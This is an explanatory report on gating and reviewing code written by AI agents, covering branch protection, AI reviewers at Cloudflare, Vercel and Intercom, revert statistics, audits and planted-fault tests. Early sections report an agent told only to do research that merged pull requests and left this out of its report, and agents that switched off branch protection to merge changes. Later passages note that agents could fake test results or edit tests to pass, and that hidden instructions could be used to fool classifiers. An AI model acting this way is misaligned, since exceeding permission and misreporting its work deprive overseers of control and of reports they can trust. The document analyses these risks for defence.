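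Instructions to agents were no substitute for settings. On 19 August, one of Bashi's agents merged two pull requests even though it had been told to do research and take no action. The agent's report didn't mention the merges, so Manji found out only from a routine query. He and his agents later wrote 45 standing rules after mistakes like this. Software fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only text that a later session might not receive.

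#### Administrator rights

Manji's account could change branch protection, so his agents could too. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. Four days later a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the number ten seconds afterwards. During an emergency security repair that began the next day, scripts switched enforcement off before each merge and back on afterwards.

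Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 changes reached the main or production branch in breach of the company's rule. Thirteen received an approval later and four never did. Agents made every change to branch protection that appears in the transcripts.

Only people should be able to edit the protection rules, and agents should be kept off the list of accounts that may bypass them. A real emergency may still justify an exception, but a person should make it and write down why in a record that agents can't edit. GitHub's audit log wasn't available on Bashi's plan, so Manji had to reconstruct the history partly from a change log that his agents had helped to write.

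#### Approvals of an earlier version

If an agent edits a change after a person has approved it, the approval applies to an earlier version of the code. GitHub can dismiss an approval when the change is edited. At Bashi, it did this 106 times between 28 September and the end of the study, on a quarter of the pull requests.

In 29 of these cases, the edit only brought the branch up to date with the shared code. One engineer said that approving again took "close to zero effort" when the change was the same. But a reviewer who gets used to approving again in seconds may do so even when the agent has added something. A program should therefore compare the approved and edited versions and show the reviewer what is new.

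GitHub also offers a lighter rule that keeps old approvals but requires approval of the result from someone other than the person who last pushed code. GitHub recommends the stricter setting if a team fears that somebody will slip unapproved code into an approved change, which is a reasonable fear for high-risk changes.

#### Unprotected branches

Agents often split a large task into a stack of pull requests, each built on the one below. On 14 October, Bashi had a stack of eight, all approved by one engineer. An agent then used Manji's account to merge each of the upper seven into the one below it, all within 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below, so six of the seven merged with an approval for an older version and before any tests had started on the new one. Those tests later passed, but they began eight to eleven minutes too late to stop the merges.

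The agent broke no rule, because the company protected only its main and production branches. The combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files still needed human approval before it could merge into the main branch. GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval, and the engineer approved the combined version 34 minutes after the last of the seven merges. At SmartBear's rough limit of 400 lines an hour, reading it all would have taken more than three hours, though the engineer had already reviewed the parts.

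A team can extend protection to its working branches, but then every step in a stack needs its own approval. Most teams need to gate only the combined change, as Bashi did, provided the final reviewer has time to examine how the parts work together.

#### Misread test results

On 1 October, Bashi's merge script wrongly recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Someone or something had re-run a failed job, and the script read the pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required check. Three of the four had a failed run on record, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. Branch protection would have caught this, but it was turned off for the emergency repair.

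The script now looks up the required check on the exact version it is about to merge. GitHub also warns that anyone with write access can set the status of any check, so an agent with that access could mark its own tests as passed. A team can prevent this by naming the one application whose results it will accept.

#### Approvals with conditions attached

Bashi's engineers sometimes approved a change on the condition that someone fix a problem. Just after the study period, one engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a correction to a figure that would otherwise have looked valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the correction.

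A reviewer who wants something fixed first should choose "request changes", which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. By default, anyone with write access can dismiss the block. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a newer setting that limits dismissal to chosen people, and agents should not be among them.

These controls may slow a team down. At Bashi, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour before 28 September to 21.7 hours afterwards. Manji doesn't attribute the whole increase to the gate, because in the same weeks the company also began merging changes one at a time, reorganised its tests and worked through a backlog.

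### What a reviewer should do with limited time

Settings can ensure that a person approves a change, but not that they understand it. Manji asked his two engineers to rate, out of 5, how much they agreed that they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One answered 3 and the other 4. If reviewers at a three-person company don't read every line, a reviewer with 30 minutes and a long change won't either, and has to choose what to examine.

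#### Confirm what the change is for

The reviewer should start with the original request, because an agent's description of its work explains what the agent did, which may not be what anyone wanted. Suppose a shop asked for a fix to stop customers from using a discount code twice, and the agent's change also alters how staff reset codes. A reviewer who had read the request would notice the extra change and, on examining it, find that the fix is missing a permission check.

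Reviewers already seem to trust the descriptions of AI-written changes less. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 respondents to rank eight review activities by the time they spend on each. "Understanding intent" from the description came first for human-written changes, with an average rank of 2.98, but fell to 4.01 for AI-written ones. Respondents were also about twice as likely to pause a review over unclear ownership when an AI had written the change (29.3% against 14.6%). If nobody can explain why a change exists or who will repair it, the reviewer should send it back before reading any code.

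#### Test one claim against something outside the change

Both of Bashi's engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested the change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One said review added little when they "read the diff on its own, like a model would".

In the shop, a reviewer could log in to a test copy of the site as an ordinary shop assistant and try to reset someone else's discount code. This takes a few minutes and would expose the flaw at once. Carefully reading the edited lines might not reveal it, because the fault is a missing line.

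One of the engineers described a test, written by an agent, that passed in the required check but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. If it really failed 60% of the time, a single run would pass 40% of the time, and an agent that ran it up to three times would get at least one pass in 78% of cases. Manji's check wouldn't catch this because it uses only the latest run. For an important change, the reviewer should run the decisive test several times.

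#### Examine the tests the agent wrote

An agent that misunderstands a task may write tests that confirm its misunderstanding. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what most often convinces them that they have checked enough. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour, but only 23.8% did for AI-written ones. Yet more respondents said they run or inspect the tests when an AI wrote the change (65.0% against 52.1%). Reviewers apparently treat an agent's tests as part of what they have to review.

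The reviewer should check that the tests' expected results come from the request, not from the code's own output. It also helps to look for a test in which someone tries to do something they aren't allowed to do. If every test of the discount code uses a manager's account, none of them will fail if an assistant has the same powers.

For AI-written changes, 55.2% of respondents said their own reasoning through the critical cases was the most convincing evidence. A reviewer can act on both this finding and the engineers' low opinion of reading alone by using reasoning to pick the most dangerous case and then trying it.

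#### State what the approval means

At Bashi, one engineer's approval meant that a person had checked the review agents' findings and accepted the change, and it didn't mean that anyone had read every line. An auditor couldn't have known this from the record. The reviewer should therefore write two or three sentences with the approval, for example:

> The request was to stop customers using a code twice. Acting as a shop assistant, I tried to reset another person's code, and the site blocked the reset. I read the new tests but not the style changes.

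Writing these sentences takes a minute and tells the next person what nobody has checked. It also prevents reviewers from approving without comment. An agent could write the same sentences, so they are useful only if they come from an account that no agent can use.

Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers who follow these steps find more faults. The evidence consists of two engineers' answers to their manager and what respondents told Rahman and colleagues they do. The main argument for the steps is that they have reviewers check for the kinds of fault that tests and AI reviewers tend to miss.

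A reviewer also has to be free to refuse. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a maintainer refused when an agent pressed him to accept harmful code.

### Letting an AI review the change first

An AI reviewer can do much of this work. One of Bashi's engineers has agents and automated checks read the code line by line, run the tests, and confirm that a change is the same as when it was last approved. The engineer still decides whether to block a change, what needs follow-up, and the final text of each review.

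#### How Cloudflare does it

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes one of the more detailed published designs, a system that reviews every merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) in the repositories that use it.

A program first sorts the change by size. A change of up to ten lines gets one general reviewer and a coordinator, and one of up to 100 lines gets a few more agents. Longer changes, and any change to a file whose path suggests that it deals with security, get the full set of up to seven specialists, which cover areas such as security, performance, documentation and the company's own engineering rules. Each specialist has a list of what to report and a list of what to ignore. Cloudflare found the list of what to ignore more useful, because without it the agents produced many theoretical warnings that developers would learn to skip.

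The coordinator then removes duplicates, drops findings it considers unreasonable, reads the code when unsure, and posts one comment. It approves the change if the findings are only suggestions, or a few warnings with no risk to the live service, and blocks the merge if any finding is critical. A human reviewer can override a block by commenting "break glass".

In its first month, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests an average of 2.7 times each. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. The average cost was $1.19 per review, or about $3.25 per merge request. In the earlier example, half an hour of an engineer's time cost $50.

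Cloudflare's review system reported about 1.2 findings per review. Cloudflare says the system finds real bugs with "impressive accuracy", but doesn't report how many false alarms it raised or how many bugs it missed. The company also highlights that people overrode the system on only 0.6% of merge requests. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because authors have easier ways to deal with a false alarm. For example, the system treats a finding as resolved if a developer replies "won't fix".

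Cloudflare also mistakenly says that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings. By its own figures, 4% of that reviewer's findings were critical, compared with 8.6% of the code quality reviewer's. The code quality reviewer produced 6,460 of the 7,425 critical findings listed, so most of the blocks probably came from ordinary bugs.

I would change three things before using this design for high-risk code. First, the system should sort changes using the team's own list of high-risk files. Otherwise, a one-line edit to the refund calculation might get only the lightest review, because it is short and the word "refund" doesn't suggest security. Second, something else must check the lock files, which record the exact version of every outside package. The system hides these files so the agents don't have to read long stretches of machine-written text, but one of them could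 contain a malicious package version. Third, only the named reviewer should be able to dismiss a serious finding on a high-risk change, since the author has an interest in dismissing it.

#### Does it narrow the reviewer's attention?

Manji warns that a person who checks an agent's findings may miss the same faults the agent did. In the earlier example, a person reading independently caught 20 of the 40 faults that an agent had missed, whereas a person who only checked the agent's findings would have caught none of them. She would save the author time by removing false alarms, but 40 faults would reach the shared code instead of 20.

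No study has yet shown how often code reviewers miss problems that an AI reviewer failed to flag. The best evidence is still an old flight simulation, in which people missed far more problems when an automated aid failed to warn them. Cloudflare doesn't report what its human reviewers look at after the AI has finished. One of Bashi's engineers tries to avoid the problem by checking the agent's findings "against real artifacts, not just against the diff". This tests the findings properly, but the engineer still starts from the agent's list and may miss problems that aren't on it.

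Cloudflare lists faults that its system regularly misses. The agents lack information about why a system was designed the way it was. They can flag a change to the way other programs call a service, but can't confirm that all of those programs still work. They also miss many faults that depend on two things happening at the same moment. It makes sense for a human reviewer to check for these problems first.

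The AI reviewer should go first, and the author should fix what it finds, so that the person doesn't spend time on typos. But the named reviewer of a high-risk change should write down what could go wrong, and try the most dangerous case, before opening the AI's report. Reading the report afterward makes the change safer if it reveals a fault the reviewer missed. The team should add any fault that only the reviewer found to the cases it uses to test the AI.

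## Introducing the gate and testing whether it works

A new gate will misjudge some changes, so a team should run it for a few weeks before letting it approve or block anything. Vercel, a web-hosting company, did this on a repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes each stage, including the conditions under which Vercel would have stopped. Vercel gains if readers find its results convincing, because it sells AI agents and the service the gate uses to reach its AI model. Vo (2026), in *How I Built 'Merge Mommy'*, used another Vercel product to build a similar reviewing agent.

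### How Vercel introduced its gate

The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and every one used to need a person's approval. They took an average of 29 hours to merge after being marked ready for review. More than half of the approvals had no comment.

Vercel built a classifier using Google's Gemini model. It reads each change's title, description and edited code, then labels the change high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes affect authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, restructuring and features that are switched off. The model has to quote lines from the edit before it gives a label, so that it looks for evidence first. Each assessment costs about five cents.

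Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high-risk, and a change to any path protected by the code owners file always needs human approval.

The classifier flags 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high-risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. It misses the remaining 7% and 8%, which can merge without a reviewer unless they touch a protected path. Phamous and colleagues give no rates for payments, authentication or infrastructure, so a team copying the design should list those folders in its code owners file rather than rely on the model to recognise them.

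The classifier also labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This default conflicts with Vercel's stated preference for unnecessary reviews over missed risks. It can miss risks caused by absent code, such as the missing permission check in the shop's discount fix, because the model has no line to quote as evidence. Treating test changes as low-risk can also miss risks, because an agent can get a failing check to pass by editing the test.

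#### Silent labels, visible labels, enforcement

At first the labels appeared only in an informational check on each pull request and did not affect who had to approve it. Vercel compared the labels with its own assessment of risk and spent about three weeks rewriting the model's instructions until the labels were accurate enough. A team that does this should set aside some changes for testing and never use them to rewrite the instructions. Otherwise it will measure only how well the instructions fit examples it has already seen.

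Next, Vercel's agent posted the label and its reasons on every pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes. Confirmed mistakes became test cases for the classifier. Vercel let the agent approve low-risk changes in place of a person only after this step. Authors could still ask for a human review of any change.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic similarly advises most customers to start Claude Approvals, the part of Claude Ship that approves changes, in "observe-only mode" and warns that the tool may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

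It is easy to measure the wrong thing during the silent stage. Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data, ran its AI reviewer silently for a week across more than 400 repositories. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, says Rewind would let the reviewer's approvals count once people agreed with it 90% of the time. When the AI approved a change and a person also reviewed it, the person agreed about 99% of the time.

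But if reviewers approve 97 of every 100 changes, a program that approved every change without reading it would match their decisions 97% of the time and pass Rewind's test. It is more useful to look at the changes that people rejected, corrected or later reverted, and count how many the new gate would have let through. A week may contain only a handful of these changes, so the team should also run the gate on older changes that caused incidents.

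The silent stage should also include attacks. Vercel removes invisible characters from the text its model reads, because they can carry hidden instructions, and tests three kinds of attack whenever it deploys the system. It never auto-approves changes from first-time contributors. An attacker would try to trick the model into labelling a dangerous change low-risk, so the worst case is a harmful merge in any folder that the fixed rules don't cover. Phamous and colleagues understate this risk when they say that a successful attack could at most get one low-risk change approved.

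#### Rules for stopping

Vercel decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times its usual 1.7%), if rollbacks of the live site rose above 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against it. Setting these limits in advance prevents a team from explaining away bad results once it has grown used to faster merges.

The revert limit of 5.1% was too loose for the purpose, though. Low-risk changes that people reviewed had a revert rate of 0.39%, so auto-merge could have made low-risk changes ten times as likely to need a revert without reaching the limit.

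The shop could instead stop the trial if three of its first 250 auto-merged changes need a revert. If the true revert rate is 0.4%, this rule will stop the trial by chance about 8% of the time. If the rate is 2%, it will do so 88% of the time. It will catch a rise to 0.8% only about a third of the time, so it mainly protects against a badly broken gate. Some events should stop the trial immediately, such as an auto-merged change that exposes customer data.

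### What Vercel's results show

After enforcement began, 671 low-risk changes merged without a human review, and Vercel reverted none of them. Another 513 low-risk changes were reviewed because someone wanted a review, and two of those needed a revert. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference". The 58% in the title must come from a different period, since 671 is only 57% of the 1,184 low-risk changes, and counting any high-risk changes would lower that share.

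That is true, but a trial of this size could have detected only a very large difference. If the unreviewed changes had the same true revert rate as the reviewed ones, 0.39%, the chance of seeing no reverts among 671 would be 0.9961<sup>671</sup>, or about 7%. Zero reverts would then be slightly lucky, so it isn't good evidence that unreviewed changes are safer.

From the zero reverts in 671 unreviewed changes, Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for such changes is probably no higher than 0.6%. The rate for reviewed changes is much less certain because it rests on two reverts. By the same method, it could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.4%. If it was really 0.1% and skipping review tripled it, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes.

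#### How many changes a fair test needs

To find out whether skipping review doubles the revert rate, a team needs far more changes. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the rate with review and p<sub>2</sub> the rate without it. The usual approximation for the number of changes needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

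The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%, n is about 5,800 per group, or 11,600 in total. Even if all 400 pull requests that Vercel's repository receives each week were low-risk, collecting that many would take 29 weeks. Incidents are even rarer, and at Meta's rate of two per thousand changes, detecting a doubling would take about 11,700 changes in each group.

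Other companies' reports of zero incidents have the same limitation. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after more than 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io, which sells customer-messaging software. At Meta's incident rate, 500 changes would cause one incident on average, and about 37% of such batches would cause none.

#### Who chose to skip review

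Another problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve, is that engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. Someone who feels unsure about a change is more likely to ask a colleague to look at it. Phamous and colleagues call the 513 reviewed changes a control group, but these changes weren't assigned to review at random.

Comparing the revert rates of reviewed and unreviewed changes can be misleading. Suppose that, without review, low-risk changes have a 0.2% chance of needing a revert when their authors feel sure about them and a 0.8% chance when they feel unsure, and that review halves both figures. If authors ask for review only when they are unsure, the reviewed changes have a revert rate of 0.4% and the unreviewed ones 0.2%. Skipping review then looks twice as safe, even though reviewing the other changes would have cut their rate to 0.1%.

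The choice may also have affected the result in the other direction. Vercel says that some teams kept reviewing to share knowledge, and those teams may write safer code than the rest. The company can't tell how much either habit affected the result. To remove the problem, a program would have to pick at random which low-risk changes a person must review.

Vercel's count of zero reverts may leave out faults that engineers fixed without a revert or haven't found yet, as may the flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied. Phamous and colleagues don't say how long they followed each change after it merged.

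#### What happened to the high-risk changes

The gate is supposed to give reviewers more time for dangerous changes, and here the results are mixed:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Time to first review of large high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| High-risk changes that Vercel counts as rubber-stamped | 12.4% | 11.9% |
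| High-risk reviews that raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |

Reviewers reached large high-risk changes much sooner, as expected when more than half of their other reviews disappear. But about one high-risk change in eight still got a silent or hasty approval. The lighter load evidently didn't change that habit, so a team can't assume reviewers will use the extra time to read more closely.

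The rise in security concerns is more encouraging, but the agent had started posting a warning with its reasons on each high-risk change. The warning may have shown some reviewers where to look for problems, and others may have just repeated it.

Vercel had one rollback in this period that was linked to an incident. It reversed a change to the rules for redirecting visitors, in code that handles requests before they reach the page. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person had reviewed, approved and merged it. Sending more changes to review would not have prevented the incident, because the gate had already sent this one. Phamous and colleagues don't say what the reviewer checked. Vercel would need to know that to decide whether the reviewer lacked time, lacked knowledge of redirects, or could only have found the fault by running the code.

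### Intercom's tenfold difference

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports a much larger contrast. Intercom's backend revert rate is 0.53% for AI-authored code and 5.39% for human-authored code. For the frontend, the part users see, the rates are 0.22% and 2.00%.

These figures, which people often cite as evidence for AI approval, compare code by who wrote it, not by who approved it. The article confuses the two when it later contrasts AI code "approved through our automated pipeline" with code that people wrote and approved. Intercom says that over 93% of its pull requests are agent-driven and a little over 19% are auto-approved. Even if agents wrote every auto-approved change, about four in five agent-driven changes weren't auto-approved. If people approved those, the low revert rates mostly describe AI code that a person approved.

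Nor do the figures show that agents write safer code. When agents handle most of the work, the changes that people still write by hand may be the hardest ones. Suppose that hard changes have a 6% revert rate and easy ones 0.3%, whoever writes them, and that 1,000 changes divide like this:

| Author | Hard changes | Easy changes | Expected reverts | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 37 | 893 | 4.9 | 0.53% |
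| People | 63 | 7 | 3.8 | 5.4% |

In the invented example, agents and people are equally reliable at each kind of work, yet the overall rates almost exactly match Intercom's backend rates. Nobody outside Intercom knows how its work is divided, so part of the difference between agents and people may be real.

Intercom piloted AI approval on just over 100 changes and reports no reverts, but with a sample that small the true revert rate could still be as high as 3%. In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 changes reached production without human review, but Intercom gives no revert rate for them. Its agent refuses to approve large changes, so the changes it approves would look safer than the rest even if it reviewed them poorly. Meta's low revert ratio for RADAR has the same weakness.

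At Intercom, downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. This may be the company's most relevant result, because downtime measures harm to customers more directly than reverts do. But Intercom changed much else about its engineering in those nine months, so it can't credit the improvement to AI approval.

### What to measure after the launch

A team that merges a few hundred changes a week can't wait six months for enough reverts, but it can learn sooner from more common outcomes. For example, by the formula above, detecting a rise from 4% to 8% in the share of changes with a serious fault takes only about 550 changes in each group.

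The Claude Code team at Anthropic mainly measures how much human time review takes. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) say in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that it tracks the number of human approvals and comments per pull request and how long each pull request waits for a person. The team treats revert and incident rates as limits, because a rise in either would mean it had only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it. These measures would reveal wasted time, but not whether the remaining approvals catch anything.

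Six measures together would give the shop a fuller picture. In the table below, a tighter gate sends more changes to a named reviewer and a looser one sends fewer:

| Measure | Reading that calls for a tighter gate | Reading that calls for a looser gate | Reading that calls for more reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of ungated changes | Auditors find changes that needed a named reviewer | No serious faults in several hundred changes, including those just below the threshold | The team keeps skipping audits for lack of time |
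| Incidents by approval route | Auto-merged changes cause harm that a reviewer could have prevented | A gated kind of change causes no harm, and its reviews rarely alter anything | Incidents come from changes that people approved in a hurry |
| Time per review, by size | Short reviews near the threshold often find serious faults | Small gated changes take a minute and never need corrections | Time per line falls sharply as changes get longer |
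| Share of reviews that change the outcome | High for changes just above the threshold | Near zero, though reviewers catch planted faults | Near zero, and busy reviewers miss planted faults |
| Age of the oldest high-risk change | Always under a day, and the audit finds risky ungated changes | Over two days, with many reviews that alter nothing | Over two days, and most reviews find real problems |
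| Planted faults caught | Reviewers catch most, and the audit finds similar faults in ungated changes | Even unhurried reviewers miss a kind of fault that an automated test can catch | Reviewers catch far fewer when the queue is long |

The team should adjust the gate for one kind of change at a time. If the team loosens the rules for documentation, configuration and package updates in the same week, it won't know which decision caused the next problem.

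#### Auditing changes that skipped review

An audit shows what the gate misses without anyone having to wait for harm to occur. Each week, a program picks some auto-merged changes at random, and a qualified person reviews them as carefully as if the merge depended on it. The program should pick the changes after they merge, so that nobody can prepare a change for inspection. The auditor should record a verdict before seeing the risk score or any AI review.

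Auditing 25 changes a week at 15 minutes each takes the shop a little over six hours, about an eighth of its review time. After 12 weeks it will have read 300 changes. If none has a serious fault, the true share of changes with one is probably below 1%. Even then, if 800 changes a week skip review, up to eight of them could have a serious fault that reading would reveal.

The team can learn faster by adding a separate sample from where mistakes are most likely, such as changes just below the threshold and folders with no owner. It shouldn't mix these results into the overall estimate, because they would make the gate look worse than it is.

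Auditors can also look for damage that never leads to a revert, such as the redundant code that GitHub warns about in agents' changes. One extra copy of a function does little harm, but if there are ten copies, developers have to fix any bug in it ten times.

A second AI model can help choose extra changes to audit. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's check of his own logs, covers 51 reviews in which other companies' models examined changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. The logs are rough evidence, because the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, some commits arrived between the two reviews, and about a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. These results are a good reason to use a different model to choose extra changes for audit, but not to let it replace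 the auditor.

#### Tracing incidents to the approval route

For every incident, revert and urgent repair, the team should record whether the faulty change merged automatically, with a named reviewer's approval, or because an administrator bypassed the rules. Rewind has automated part of this. When an incident report mentions a pull request that the AI approved, its system flags it and shows the original verdict.

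The team should divide the number of faults from each route by the number of changes merged through it, counting each fault in the month its change merged so that fast growth doesn't distort the rate.

The right fix also depends on where the process failed. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* reports that the Claude Code team asks in its incident reviews which layer of checks should have caught the problem. If the gate let a dangerous change through as low-risk, a team should tighten the sorting rule. If a reviewer approved the change, as in Vercel's redirect incident, a tighter gate would only give that reviewer more to read.

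Incident surveys can't show whether the gate works. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders linked an incident in the past six months to AI coding tools. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools, and the figure doesn't show how those changes were approved. Undo's suggestion to track defect rates and time to resolution is sensible, especially if a team separates the results by how changes were approved.

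#### Reading the reviewers' own numbers

Time per review is useful only if the team compares it across changes of different sizes. An average over all changes might have hidden the pattern that Salesforce noticed in its largest pull requests. The measure also has to count only the time reviewers spend reading. High-risk changes at Customer.io took about a day to approve, compared with a median of 3.5 hours for all changes before the AI reviewer was introduced. Bates considers this correct because such changes need human judgement, but the figure doesn't show how much of that day reviewers spent reading.

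A review changes the outcome if it leads to a correction in what the code does, an extra safeguard or a decision not to merge. Renaming a variable shouldn't count. At Vercel, reviewers formally requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, and 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments. Phamous and colleagues take results like these as proof that mandatory review was "theater", but one would also see them if reviewers weren't reading the code. A low share of reviews that change the outcome therefore can't justify a looser gate until an audit or a planted-fault test shows that there was little to find.

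The team should measure the age of the oldest high-risk change from when it is ready for review until someone decides on it, because a change can get a quick first comment and then wait a week for a decision. If that age jumps, the team should follow its spike procedure before changing the gate.

None of these numbers should become a target for individual reviewers. Reviewers rewarded for changing the outcome will ask for unnecessary corrections, and those rewarded for speed will skim.

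#### Planting faults

A team can measure the share of faults that reviewers catch by planting some. It writes realistic changes with known faults, such as a missing permission check, sends them through the normal review process and counts how many of the faults reviewers catch. The earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile depends on this share, which no other measure in the plan estimates directly.

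A small team will struggle to run enough test reviews to measure precisely how many faults reviewers catch. If they catch ten of 20 planted faults, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, as in the earlier examples, would take about 385 planted faults at each level of workload. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% would take about 40 at each level, or 80 reviews for two levels. At half an hour each, those reviews would take 40 hours, or four days of the shop's entire capacity.

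Planted faults also deceive colleagues. In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed patches to study the review process. Nobody should plant faults in another organisation's project without its agreement. Within its own projects, a company should tell reviewers that tests will happen, though not when, and let them object. It should reveal each fault as soon as the reviewer decides on the change, report results only for the whole group, and keep those results out of performance assessments.

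A planted fault must never reach customers. The test change should sit on a branch that the repository blocks from merging, regardless of approvals, and at least two people should keep a list of all the faults in circulation. No one should plant faults during an outage or a spike, even though reviewers are most likely to miss them then. Reviewers will probably be more alert than usual because they know that tests are happening and because planting makes faults more common, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

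The team can avoid the deception by replaying old incidents. It gives the AI reviewer and the classifier the changes that caused those incidents, in their original form, and counts how many they flag. Anthropic's estimate for past claude.ai bugs comes from this kind of test. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every incident into a test case and keeps a change to the AI reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it improves the reviewer's score.

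Old incidents test people less well because the engineers who fixed them remember the answers. Such incidents also include only faults that somebody eventually noticed. A reviewer can score well by approving nothing, so the team should include harmless changes and count false alarms. After a new model passes, the team should run it silently alongside the old one for a few weeks before its approvals count.
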